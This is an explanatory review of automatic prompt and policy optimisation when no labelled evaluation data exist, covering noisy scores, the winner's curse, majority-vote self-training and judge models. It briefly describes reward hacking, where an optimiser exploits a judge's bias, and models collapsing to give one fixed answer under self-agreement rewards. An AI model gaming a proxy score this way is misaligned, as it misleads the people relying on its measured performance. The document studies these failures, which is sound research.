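# Feedback signals for automated prompt and policy optimisation without labelled evaluation data

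## How a system tunes its own prompt, and what the score is for

In automatic prompt optimisation, a computer program rewrites the instructions given to a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, tests the new wording, and keeps it if some measure of performance rises. Small changes in the instructions can make a large difference. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, tested different opening sentences with one Google model on a collection of school mathematics problems. The model solved 34.0% of them with no opening sentence, 71.8% with "Let's think step by step", and 80.2% with "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which a program had found. People still mostly look for such sentences by trial and error, and Wolfe, in *Automatic Prompt Optimization*, points out that this is already optimisation, done by a person.

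A program that tunes a prompt in a person's place needs a score to guide its changes. The score usually comes from a set of cases with known right answers, which many organisations don't have. A shop may have a hundred thousand old customer conversations but no reliable record of which ones went well. The score must then come from something else, such as how often the model's answers agree with each other, another model's assessment, or what happened after each decision. Whether an optimiser can safely rely on these signals depends on what they measure and what it uses the score for.

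### One turn of the loop

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to handle refund requests. For each request, the model pays the refund, refuses it, or passes the case to staff. Its *prompt*, the text it receives with every request, has three sentences, which tell the model to pay refunds requested within 30 days of delivery, refuse later requests, and pass unclear cases to staff. (Longer prompts also contain worked examples and stored notes.) Whoever wrote the prompt forgot that the shop's terms give customers a year to return faulty goods.

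For now, the shop has some known answers, because an experienced member of staff has written down the correct action for each of 20 old requests. Each of these answers is a *label*, a trusted statement of the right answer, or of the quality of an answer, for one case. One turn of the loop then goes as follows.

1. The assistant handles the 20 requests with its current prompt.
2. A scoring program compares each action with its label. Fourteen match, so the score is 14/20, or 0.70.
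3. A second language model reads the six failures. Four of them concern goods that broke after the first month, and the assistant refused all four.
4. The second model proposes an edit, one added sentence: faulty goods qualify for a refund for a year after delivery.
5. The assistant handles the same 20 requests with the new prompt. It now gets those four right, but it loses one that it had right before, by paying a customer who called a coat faulty because the colour did not suit her. The score is 17/20, or 0.85.
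6. Since 0.85 is more than 0.70, the new prompt replaces the old one and the next turn starts from there. Had the score fallen, the edit would have gone in the bin.

The *optimiser* is the whole procedure that proposes changes and keeps the ones that score better. The *metric* is the rule that turns an output into a number. Here it gives 1 if the action matches the label and 0 otherwise. If the shop had no labels, it might ask a language model whether each action was fair under the shop's terms. A language model that scores or compares outputs is called a *judge*.

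Accidents like the one with the coat in step 5 are common. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) tracks individual test items through prompt optimisation and finds new failures even when the total score rises. Some of the changes may have nothing to do with the edit, because answers also changed when the experimenters ran the same prompt twice.

### True quality and the measured score

A *policy*, written π, is a rule that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities of actions. An assistant with a fixed prompt is an example. The probabilities matter because a language model's output is partly random, so the same request might lead to a payment nine times in ten and to a referral one time in ten.

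What the shop cares about is how well the policy does on the requests that customers will actually send. Call this its *true quality*:

J(π) = E[q(x, a)]

Here x is a request, a is the action that π takes on it, q(x, a) is how good that action really is on a scale from 0 to 1, and E stands for the average over all the requests to come and over the chance in the model's answers. Nobody observes J(π). The optimiser works with a measured score instead:

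Ĵ(π) = (1/n) × [s(x₁, a₁) + … + s(xₙ, aₙ)]

Ĵ is the average of the metric s over the n cases that the shop happens to have. Any such stand-in for true quality is called a *proxy*. In the example, Ĵ was 0.70 for the old prompt and 0.85 for the new one.

Ĵ can differ from J for two reasons. The first is that twenty requests are a small sample, and a different twenty would have given different numbers. Adding more cases shrinks this error. The second is that s may differ from q, which more cases won't fix. A judge that favours courteous wording will give high marks to a polite refusal of a valid claim, however many requests it scores. Trusted labels keep s close to q. Without them, an optimiser can raise Ĵ by exploiting the judge's bias while the refunds get no better, a failure known as reward hacking.

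The formal statements of the problem do not show this difference. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as the highest expected value of a metric over pairs (x, m), where m is whatever the evaluator knows about the case, such as a right answer, a marking scheme or a set of software tests. The formula is still valid if m is empty and the metric is a judge's opinion. The same optimiser will run on it, and nothing in its output will show that the score now means something else.

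### Changing the text or changing the model

Prompt optimisation does not change a model's *weights*, the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets. *Simplicity Goes Far* (2026) defines the problem as a search over prompts with the weights held constant and a limit on the number of trial runs. This approach is practical because training adjusts weights by computing gradients, the direction in which each number should move, and a customer who reaches a model through a company's interface sees only its text output, so cannot compute them. Words are also discrete, as Wolfe notes, so they cannot be adjusted by small amounts.

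Prompt changes can compete with weight changes. Agrawal and colleagues compared their prompt optimiser, GEPA, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts weights according to numerical rewards. On a small open model, Qwen3 8B, the average over six benchmarks was 45.2 at the start, 48.9 after GRPO with 24,000 trial runs, and 54.9 after GEPA with about 3,900. GRPO remained ahead on one of the six, a set of competition mathematics problems. The prompts written for Qwen3 8B also raised the average of a different company's model by 9 points, which new weights for Qwen3 8B could not do. Staff can also read the new refund prompt and delete a bad sentence from it.

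Prompt tuning can only draw on what the model can already do. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) concludes that a better prompt can fix how a model goes about a task but cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks. A third option, besides optimising weights or prompts, is to generate many answers and pick the one with the best score. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares all three approaches and argues that an error in the score can misdirect any of them.

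### What successive optimisers read

Early optimisers used only a score as feedback. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced APE, in which a language model is given a few inputs with their correct outputs and generates many instructions that could have produced them. APE scores each instruction on a small batch of labelled examples, drops the weak ones and tests the rest further. The best instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 short language tasks in the set.

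OPRO, the method of Yang and colleagues, gives the optimiser a list of earlier prompts with their accuracy, worst first, followed by a few sample problems and a request for a better prompt. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) prints such a list, in which "The answer is" scores 51 and "Let's solve the problem" scores 72. The optimiser can pick up a pattern from this list, but it cannot tell which problems either prompt got wrong, or why.

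ProTeGi, introduced by Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, added an explanation of why a prompt fails. The optimiser runs a prompt on 64 labelled examples, collects the errors in groups of four, and asks a model what in the prompt could have led to them. Another call edits the prompt to address the criticism. (Steps 3 and 4 of the refund loop do the same on a smaller scale.) The criticism plays the role that a gradient plays in training. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) extended the analogy to systems that make several model calls, passing criticism of the final answer back through each call to the text that shaped it. With a stronger model as critic, this method raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on an object-counting task from 77.8% to 91.9% after drawing only 36 training examples.

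DSPy and MIPRO approach prompt tuning from software engineering. In DSPy (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023), a developer supplies a metric, some training inputs and a program that calls a language model one or more times. DSPy runs the program, keeps the runs whose final output passes the metric, and puts them into the prompts as worked examples. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPRO, which proposes instructions as well as examples. It then fits a statistical model to the scores of small batches to predict which combination of instructions and examples will do best.

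GEPA gives its optimiser the most information: the model's reasoning, its calls to other software and their results, and any text the evaluator produced while scoring, such as the error message behind a zero. A trace of a run might show that the refund assistant looked up the delivery date, counted 41 days and refused the refund without reading the customer's description of the broken zip. That helps the optimiser find the fault far more than a score of 0.70 does.

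APE, OPRO and ProTeGi require labelled cases. TextGrad needs them for tuning prompts, but it can also improve a single answer using only a model's criticism. The other three require a metric, and need labels only if the metric uses them; DSPy accepts training examples that contain only inputs. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) also treats labels as optional in its general definition of the field. The software can run without labels in these cases, but someone still has to supply a metric that tracks true quality, and most of the published gains come from tasks with known answers.

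### Three jobs of feedback

The refund loop used the same labels to rank the candidates, identify what was wrong with the old prompt, and confirm that the new prompt was an improvement. Sharing the labels makes it easy to miss that these are three separate uses of feedback, and that a signal can be good enough for one but useless for another.

Ranking candidates tolerates more error in the score than any other use of it. The better candidate only has to score higher more often than not, and a mistake wastes one round of search. Ranking also uses most of the computation. Agrawal and colleagues report that most of GEPA's trial runs served only to choose among candidates, and that it learned from between 79 and 737 runs per task. *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) therefore builds up its pool of candidates using training feedback, which takes less computation, and runs full validation afterwards.

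Diagnosing a prompt's faults requires reasons but not a numerical score. *AskALCF* (2026) describes a support assistant for users of a supercomputing centre. Experts correct the assistant's choices and write down why, and these reasons become proposed changes to its rules. When a model writes the diagnosis, its errors carry over into later steps. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) describes a typical chain of three calls, in which the first comments on the outputs, the second turns the comments into advice about the prompt, and the third applies the advice. If the first call wrongly criticises a correct refusal, the later calls cannot detect the mistake, and it becomes a standing instruction.

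Certifying is the hardest job for a score, because when a search picks the best-scoring of thirty candidates, that candidate owes part of its score to luck with the cases in the batch. *SPLICE* (2026) reports an example from a task of grading the sentiment of sentences. On the validation cases, which guided the search, accuracy rose from 54.0 for the starting prompt to 59.9 for the winner. On separate test cases it rose only from 56.2 to 56.3, so nearly the whole validation gain was noise. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* found a smaller loss across five benchmarks, where gains on unseen cases averaged about 61% of the gains on validation cases.

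The standard precaution is to use separate data for each step. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) used training examples to find failures, validation examples to choose between prompts, and a test set once, at the end. Suppose the refund shop does the same and labels 100 fresh requests for the final test. The old prompt gets 71 right and the new one gets 76, because the edit fixed 11 requests and broke 6. If the edit were equally likely to fix or break each of those 17 requests, it would still fix 11 or more about one time in six. The result is therefore weak evidence that the edit helps at all, let alone by the 15 points that the first 20 requests suggested.

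According to *Compile as Hypothesis*, existing optimisers deploy the best-scoring candidate without comparing it case by case with the original prompt. The paper's own comparisons found no statistically significant gain in accuracy on frontier reasoning models. Some of those models had no room to improve (one answered all 60 competition mathematics problems correctly), but six optimisation methods also tied on 190 harder questions where improvement was possible. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), however, reports that GEPA raised average accuracy on chess puzzles for six of eight recent models. Whether an optimised prompt is any better seems to depend on the model and the task, which is a reason to check each time.

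### Where a score can come from without labels

*UPA* (2026) divides prompt optimisers into those that depend on known answers and those that don't. The recent label-free methods it lists all rely on a language model's preferences between pairs of outputs. Other label-free signals exist, and the refund assistant could use any of them.

- The model itself can provide a score: the assistant handles the same request five times, and if four of the five actions agree, the request counts as 0.8.
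- A judge can provide one, as in *PrefPO* (2026), where a model compares the outputs of two prompts against written criteria and passes its preference and its reasons to the optimiser.
- People's reactions can provide one, whether as customers' ratings of the assistant or as choices between two replies, and *REprompt* (2026) cites work that tunes prompts on human preferences alone.
- Events after the decision can provide one through an *outcome signal*, a recorded fact about what followed, such as the customer reopening the case within 30 days.

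All four are cheaper to collect than an expert's labels, but none is a trusted judgement that the shop should have paid the refund.

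## What is lost when there are no labelled cases

### Why labels are missing

One experienced employee provided the refund shop's 20 labels. Providing thousands more would take a great deal of her time, and a doctor's or lawyer's time costs far more. But some obstacles would remain even if experts worked for free.

Many tasks have no single right answer. A decision to "pay", "refuse" or "pass to staff" can be labelled with one word, and that label stays valid however the prompt changes. An email explaining a refusal, however, can be worded acceptably in many ways. An expert can mark one email, but the next version of the prompt will produce a different one, and the old mark will not apply to it. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) tuned a system that searches documents and writes reports with citations. Language models judged the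 citations, and one author checked a sample of 48 by hand.

Sometimes the correct label is known only after the assistant has to decide. A customer may claim that a zip broke in normal use, and the workshop finds out three weeks later that somebody forced it. Labels also go out of date. If the shop starts selling headphones, its labels for coats no longer represent the requests it receives, and if it changes its terms, some of the labelled actions become wrong. Experts can disagree too. One may call a sole that wore through in five months faulty while another calls it ordinary wear, so the label depends on which expert was on duty.

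### How far luck can carry a score

Suppose a prompt handles 60% of all refund requests correctly. On a random batch of 20 it should get about 12 right, but an easy batch might give 14 and a hard one 10. The standard error, which is the typical size of this chance deviation, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.6 × 0.4/20) ≈ 0.11

or 11 percentage points. About one batch in four will put this prompt below 50% or above 70%.

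An optimiser makes matters worse, because it tries many prompts and keeps the one with the highest score. A prompt with 60% true accuracy has only a 1.6% chance of getting 17 or more of the 20 right. But among 100 such prompts with independent errors, there is an 80% chance that at least one will, and the best score will average about 86%. The shop would install the winner expecting 86% and get 60%. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it arises whenever someone compares several options on one labelled set and reports the best score. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that this happens even when no model is trained.

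Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, give a rule of thumb for its size. If no candidate is really better than the original prompt, the best of k candidates will still seem to gain about

(σ/√n) × √(2 ln k)

where n is the number of cases and σ is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences between a candidate and the original. The formula runs somewhat high, and its authors treat it as an order of magnitude. It does show where the remedy lies. Going from 10 candidates to 100 raises the false gain by only about 40%, while four times as many cases cut it in half.

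### Comparing prompts on the same cases

The 86% figure applies when luck affects each prompt's score independently, as it would if each prompt answered a different 20 requests. Most optimisers test all their candidates on the same cases, so much of the luck is common to all of them.

Suppose every prompt gets the same 10 of the 20 requests right and the same 6 wrong, and has an even chance on each of the other 4. Each prompt still gets 12 right on average, and any two prompts disagree on about 2 of the 20. Each prompt has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all 4 uncertain requests right, so at least one of the 100 prompts almost certainly will. The winner scores 14/20, or 70%. That score still overstates the prompt's true quality of 60%, but by 10 points instead of 26.

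Scoring prompts on the same cases helps the optimiser rank them. It is less useful for estimating how good the winning prompt is, because an easy batch raises every prompt's score.

### How many cases a small improvement takes

Suppose the old prompt is right on 80% of requests and a new one on 82%. By the usual standard, a test should wrongly report a difference only 5% of the time when the prompts are equally good, so the observed gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors. The test should also detect a real gap 80% of the time, which requires the true gap to be another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold. There must therefore be enough labelled cases for the two-point gap to equal at least 2.8 standard errors.

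If each prompt answers its own n requests, the squared standard error of the gap is the sum of the two variances divided by n. Setting 0.02 equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

n = 2.8² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.82 × 0.18)/0.02² ≈ 6,000

cases per prompt, or 12,000 labels in all.

Now let both prompts answer the same requests. Only those on which one is right and the other wrong carry any information. If these make up 10% of the total, the new prompt wins on 6% and the old one on 4%. The difference per case is +1, −1 or 0, with a variance of 0.10 − 0.02², so

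n = 2.8² × (0.10 − 0.02²)/0.02² ≈ 2,000

cases, which serve for both prompts. At five minutes a request, the employee would need about a month of full-time work to label them.

The 10% is an assumption, and the number of cases needed depends heavily on it. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* found that between 6% and 35% of test items changed between right and wrong after optimisation. Detecting the same two-point gain would take about 1,200 shared cases at 6% and 6,900 at 35%.

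Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, measured how much two runs disagree when nothing has changed. They ran the same model twice on 200 mathematics problems, with randomness in its word choice turned off. Its answers still changed between right and wrong on 7.5% of the problems, mainly because servers process requests in batches. In a further comparison, sending requests one at a time cut the changes from 8% to 2%. A shop can run its old prompt twice to learn how much disagreement to expect when the prompt stays the same.

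Mistakes in the labels further increase the number of cases needed. If the only choice is to pay or refuse a request, and one label in ten is wrong at random, a prompt that is really right 80% of the time will score 74%, and one that is right 82% of the time will score 75.6%. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.6, so the comparison needs about 3,100 shared cases instead of 2,000.

### The coin-flip study

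In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, published in April, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six prompt optimisation methods with Claude Haiku 4.5. They gave each method about 100 candidate prompts and 20 training questions, arguing that most practitioners have no more data than this. They ran each method three times on each of four tasks, for 72 runs in total, and tested the winning prompts on 100 new questions. In 49% of the runs, the optimised prompt scored lower than the unoptimised one.

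Results differed sharply between tasks, which the average does not show. On three tasks, the mean change across methods was slightly negative, between −0.2 and −0.8 points. On the fourth, HelpSteer2, all six methods improved the score, and the best raised it from 68.0 to 74.8. That task required ratings in JSON against a set of criteria. The model could produce this format but did so only when told to, and every method that scored 74 or more had found that instruction.

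"Coin flip" is therefore a loose description. Forty-nine per cent of 72 is 35 runs. If none of the 18 runs on HelpSteer2 was among them, then about 65% of the runs on the other three tasks scored below the baseline, though mostly by very little. A method with no effect would also score below the baseline about half the time. The results fit a simpler explanation, in which optimisation found one large, obvious improvement where one was available and otherwise had no effect that 100 test questions could detect.

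Zhang and colleagues blame noisy scores for many of the failures, and a separate experiment gives some idea of how large the noise is. They ran 100 combinations of prompts for a pair of cooperating models on the same 30 questions. Question difficulty explained between 19% and 91% of the variation in scores, depending on the task and model, while the choice of prompt for either model explained less than 1%. Such variation can hide the difference between prompts if each one answers different questions, but most of it cancels if they all answer the same ones.

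The study's scores came from a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a prompt that helped in ways those scores did not reflect could count as a failure. The study tested only mid-tier or cheaper models, and the pattern of gains varied between them. On Amazon's Nova Lite, only one of the six methods improved results on HelpSteer2, while four improved results on a task where Haiku had shown almost no benefit.

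The paper also recommends a quick test before any optimisation, which is to write 10 to 20 prompts, try them on 20 questions, and go ahead only if the best one beats the unoptimised prompt by more than 2 points. This test separated the one successful task from the other three. It would be of little use with right-or-wrong scoring, because one lucky answer in 20 adds 5 points. Graded scores vary less, but four tasks are weak evidence for a threshold.

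### Audits since then

Later audits agree that small sets exaggerate gains, but several of them also find gains that are plainly real.

Giummarra and colleagues tested GEPA and SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits a standing document of advice and keeps an edit only if the score rises on a separate selection set. They scored answers with fixed rules and used no judge. On competition mathematics, GEPA raised accuracy from 85.2% to 90.8% with one model and from 82.8% to 90.4% with another. With the second model, 22 of the 250 test answers changed from wrong to right and 3 from right to wrong. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, neither optimiser helped either model.

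The same audit estimated how large a gain luck alone would have produced. To simulate a candidate with no real advantage, it took the case-by-case differences between the chosen prompt and the original, subtracted the average gain, and gave each difference a random sign. It simulated as many candidates as the optimiser had tried, recorded the largest gain, and repeated this 20,000 times. SkillOpt had gained 6.0 points on 50 mathematics problems after 20 attempts, but luck alone typically produced 6.2, and on unseen problems the gain was only 0.4. GEPA had also gained 6.0 points, on 100 problems with only 3 candidates. Luck alone would have produced 4.9 or more only one time in twenty, and most of GEPA's gain held on unseen problems.

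The clearest success comes from Lumer and colleagues, who tested their research system on 500 tasks about topics the optimiser had not seen. The average score rose from 0.702 to 0.781, and two repeats of the whole optimisation gained more. On the 24 tasks used to choose the prompt, the gain was 0.202, or 2.6 times as large. Lumer and colleagues conclude that most of this exaggeration came from choosing the prompt on a small set with a noisy judge. The optimiser had also filled nearly half of the prompt with copied training questions and answers, but the score on those questions rose by only 0.090, so the copying was probably not the main cause.

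The table gives gains in points of the score that guided each choice.

| Comparison | Cases used to choose | Gain on those cases | Gain on unseen cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giummarra and colleagues: GEPA, mathematics | 100 | +6.0 | +4.4 |
| Giummarra and colleagues: SkillOpt, mathematics | 50 | +6.0 | +0.4 |
| Giummarra and colleagues: SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | +15.6 | −3.2 |
| Lumer and colleagues: GEPA, cited reports | 24 | +20.2 | +7.9 |
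| *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*: average of 17 runs | 14 to 32 | +7.9 | +5.2 |

The reversal on HotpotQA is probably too large to be luck alone. The starting prompt scored 62.0 on the selection questions and the unoptimised prompt scored 82.2 on the test questions, so the two sets, or how they were scored, may have differed. *Simplicity Goes Far* gives a clearer example of an unrepresentative set. When its optimiser used the first 15 of 45 mathematics problems for selection, the winning prompt scored 73.3 on those problems and 46.0 on the test. The winner scored 66.7 and 55.3 when the 15 were chosen at random, and 55.6 and 53.3 when all 45 were used. These are single runs, but they suggest that a small random sample is better than a convenient one.

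Noise also reduces real improvement, because it makes the search pass over better prompts. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) ran the optimiser MIPROv2 on TREC, a question-classification task, and chose among the same proposed instructions using validation sets of two sizes. Choosing on 16 cases gave a gain of 5.8 points on unseen questions, while choosing on a larger set gave 11.4. However, *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (Nie, Daull and colleagues, 2026) found that showing the optimiser more examples per round did not steadily improve results on unseen cases.

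*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) reports the worst result. With 30 training examples, GEPA reduced a prompt's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 62.4% to 34.0%, while a fixed prompt written for the task scored 70.0%. The test used Singh's own version of GEPA, in a paper that introduces an alternative, and had only 50 questions. The result is therefore better treated as evidence that GEPA can make a prompt much worse than as an estimate of how often it does.

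Chance may not explain all the failures. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) compares 2,095 successive revisions made with DSPy. On multi-step tasks, revisions that added redundant material did about 6 points worse than others, and those that told the model to monitor its own reasoning did about 6 points better. These were the only 2 of 60 comparisons that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. The data are also observational, and an optimiser may add material when a prompt is already performing badly.

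### Does scarcity make the optimiser blind?

The argument that scarce labels leave an optimiser without feedback relies on several claims, some stronger than others.

A team that can't get thousands of labels can often still get a hundred. At five minutes each, the shop's employee could label 100 requests in little more than a working day. For tasks like the refund decision, where an expert can decide most cases immediately, a team with no labels has often chosen not to collect them.

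A few labels can reveal large differences between prompts, though they cannot separate 80% from 82%. In one of the tests in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, an optimised prompt fixed 12 of 42 tasks and broke 2. If each change had been equally likely to be a fix or a break, a result this good would occur less than once in a hundred times. The refund prompt failed on 4 of 20 requests because it had no rule about faulty goods. An optimiser can find a fault of that size with very little data, but it will miss the small improvements that come afterwards.

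Information can also come from sources other than labels. Those 42 tasks came from IFBench, where a program checks whether an answer meets set requirements, so nobody has to write down a correct answer. Written criticism helps too. Lumer and colleagues ran their optimiser with comments on each aspect of the citations, and again with the same judgements reduced to one number. Performance on unseen tasks rose by 0.075 with the comments and fell by 0.021 with the single number, although each figure averages only two runs.

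Scoring a policy on more cases with a substitute for labels reduces the noise in the score but not its bias, the average amount by which the substitute overrates or underrates the policy. This undermines the usually unstated claim that more cases can make up for a poor substitute. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) offers a statistical correction for the luck involved in picking the best of many candidates. It works even when the candidates' errors are related, but it does not correct a score that measures the wrong thing.

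Suppose again that the old refund prompt is right 80% of the time and the new one 82%, and that a judge that overrates courteous refusals scores them 86% and 83%. The error would cancel if the judge overrated both prompts equally, but it overrates the old one by 6 points and the new one by 1, so the comparison is wrong by 5 points. On 100,000 old conversations the noise in each score is only about a tenth of a point, so the optimiser will reject the better prompt almost every time. With 40 labelled requests, and prompts that disagree on 10% of them, the standard error of the comparison is √(0.10/40), which is also 5 points. Forty trusted labels would therefore compare these two prompts about as accurately as any number of the judge's verdicts. To discover the bias, the shop would need some requests for which a person had established the right action, because collecting more verdicts would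 only reduce the noise in the judge's scores.

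## Using a model's own verdicts as the signal

A team without labels can score its prompts by how often the assistant's actions agree across runs, or by a judge model's verdicts. Both signals require only computing time. How well they separate good prompts from bad ones depends largely on whether the model's mistakes vary from run to run or stay the same.

### When a majority is right

Suppose a request has only two possible actions, pay or refuse, and the assistant picks the right one 70% of the time. The shop runs it five times and takes the more common action. If the runs are independent, at least three of the five will be right with probability

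10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

so the vote beats a single run. If the assistant is right only 40% of the time, the same sum gives 0.32, and the vote makes matters worse. More runs exaggerate both effects: with 25 of them, 70% becomes 98% and 40% becomes 15%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule. As the number of runs grows, the majority becomes certain to be right, provided that the runs are independent and each is right more than half the time.

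Using agreement as a score also assumes that agreement rises and falls with correctness, which votes alone can't establish. On a two-way question, an assistant that is right nine times in ten produces the same split of votes as one that is wrong nine times in ten. Agreement is a fair guide only if the assistant is usually right, which is what the shop wanted to find out.

The 84% also assumes that every request is equally hard. Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time on 60 requests out of 100 and 40% of the time on the other 40. Its average is still 70%, but the majority is right on only 72 of the 100, because the errors are concentrated on the same requests. If it were always right on 70 and always wrong on 30, voting would not improve accuracy, even though the votes would agree on all 100.

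The refund prompt's missing rule on faulty goods is a flaw of this kind. The assistant will probably refuse to refund a coat with a broken zip all five times, for an agreement of 1.0. Suppose that with the corrected prompt it pays four times and refuses once, because it now has to decide whether the fault is genuine. If agreement on all four faulty-goods requests drops to 0.8 in this way, the average over all 20 requests falls by 0.04. An optimiser that maximises agreement would therefore reject the correction, and it would give the maximum score to a prompt that read "refuse every request".

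Disagreement is more informative, because if five runs produce two different actions and only one can be right, at least one run was wrong. The shop can therefore use split votes to find requests where its instructions are unclear, though it can't learn from them what the instructions should be.

Researchers who have tried agreement as a measure of prompt quality are cautious about it. In *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticise an earlier method, GLaPE, arguing that consistency and effectiveness do not rise together in any simple way. In *Knowing How to Edit*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran 11,530 prompts ten times each and checked which of several quality measures predicted accuracy. They kept four, including consistency, but needed known answers to learn how to combine them. They also describe existing measures as often only weakly or inconsistently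 related to performance.

Agreement between a model's answers can also supply labels. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *In-context Demonstration Matters*, run a model several times on each unlabelled case, keep the cases where enough runs agree, and tune the prompt to reproduce the majority's answers. They warn that relying on the confident cases alone can reinforce the model's biases. Their method, PAPO, therefore shows the model similar cases with its own current answers as worked examples, which makes the labels more consistent across the whole collection. Consistent labels can still be wrong. The refund assistant refuses every faulty-goods request, so its wrong answers would be consistent with each other.

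### Training on the majority's answer

Most evidence on optimising a system to agree with itself comes from experiments that change a model's weights. *TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the problems it has to answer without seeing the correct answers. Each problem goes through four steps.

1. The model writes many answers.
2. A program finds the most common final answer and treats it as the label.
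3. Every answer that matches the label gets a reward of 1, and every other answer gets 0.
4. Training adjusts the weights to make the rewarded answers more likely.

*TTRL* reports that the trained model became more accurate than the majority votes that were supposed to limit its accuracy, and nearly as accurate as a model trained on the true answers to the same problems.

Part of the explanation is that a wrong label does less damage than one might expect. *TRUER* (2026) describes a "lucky hit" effect. Suppose the right answer is 42, and of ten attempts, three give 36, one gives 42, and the other six each give a different wrong number. The label is the most common answer, 36, but those six still correctly get zero, so six of the ten rewards are correct. Even so, the only answer that training makes more likely is 36. This protection also requires many possible wrong answers. If the only choices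 are pay and refuse, a wrong majority makes every reward wrong.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under a majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1 as training proceeds, whether or not that answer is right.

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports such a collapse. Self-training on a set of test problems improved the model's majority vote on them. With longer training, however, the reward that the model assigned itself suddenly jumped, and its accuracy on held-out problems fell sharply at about the same time. An example in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows what this can look like. After 846 training steps, a small model reached the correct answer to a chemistry question, 68.4 grams, but then gave its final answer as 0. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel after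 deriving the right formula. All its attempts agreed, so the reward was 1.0. Training had changed the model's weights so that it gave the same answer to different questions, much as a prompt can make a model refuse every refund.

The damage can be superficial. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that a model whose voting accuracy in mathematics had collapsed did about as well as before on programming and general-knowledge tests, probably because it had learned only to insert a fixed final answer. Other methods skip the vote and reward the model for certainty, that is, for putting most of its probability on a few possible next words. These methods also collapsed, but their output narrowed to a very small set of words.

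Agreement can also rise without accuracy, a less dramatic failure that is harder to notice. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained one model on competition problems, once with voted labels and once with true ones. Agreement rose much faster with the voted labels, but accuracy did not rise with it. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of wrong majority answers rises sharply with problem difficulty. Agreement is therefore least reliable on hard cases, where a shop would most want a second opinion.

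### Repairs proposed in 2026

Much of the newest work tries to make the votes more reliable. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) gives positive rewards only when the consensus is strong, because rewarding weak majorities amplifies noise. This would help with requests where the assistant's votes split three to two, but not with the faulty coats, where its votes are unanimous.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such repairs are limited. A voted label can be wrong because the wrong answer happened to win in a small sample, or because it would win however many answers the model produced. They conclude that the second error is generally impossible to detect without outside information, so their method addresses only the first. The method matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30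 combinations of model and benchmark.

Voted labels can also become less accurate during training. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises earlier repairs for treating the failure of these labels as fixed. If the correct answer stops appearing among the samples, no vote-counting method can recover it. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes TTRL-Guard, a safeguard that detects when correct answers are disappearing and intervenes before a wrong majority becomes entrenched. The survey adds that the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

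Outside information addresses the cause of the collapse. *Tool Verification* weights each vote by the result of a check with an external tool. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) supplied true labels for selected problems on which the majority was wrong, and this substantially reduced the collapse. The experimenters used the true answers to choose these problems, which a team without labelled data could not do, so the result is better evidence about the cause than about a practical remedy.

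None of this suits tasks with several good answers. *MS-TTRL* (2026) notes that most methods rely on how often an answer appears, which penalises valid but less common ones. Two good emails explaining a refusal will rarely match word for word, so a shop can't take a majority vote on them.

These training experiments made hundreds of small changes to a model's weights. A prompt optimiser makes fewer, coarser changes and may collapse less often, but one bad sentence in the prompt is enough to give the refund assistant perfect agreement.

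### Scoring one output or comparing two

A judge can assess finished replies in two ways. In *pointwise* scoring, it gives a single reply a mark, perhaps from 1 to 5. In *pairwise* comparison, it picks the better of two replies to the same request.

The argument for using a judge is that checking a reply can be easier than producing one. The refund assistant has to read the request, find the delivery date, apply the terms and write a reply, while the judge only has to look for a mistake in the result. The judge may also have more information, such as the shop's full terms. Comparisons need no absolute scale, so a judge that scores too generously, or more harshly on some days than others, may still recognise the better of two replies.

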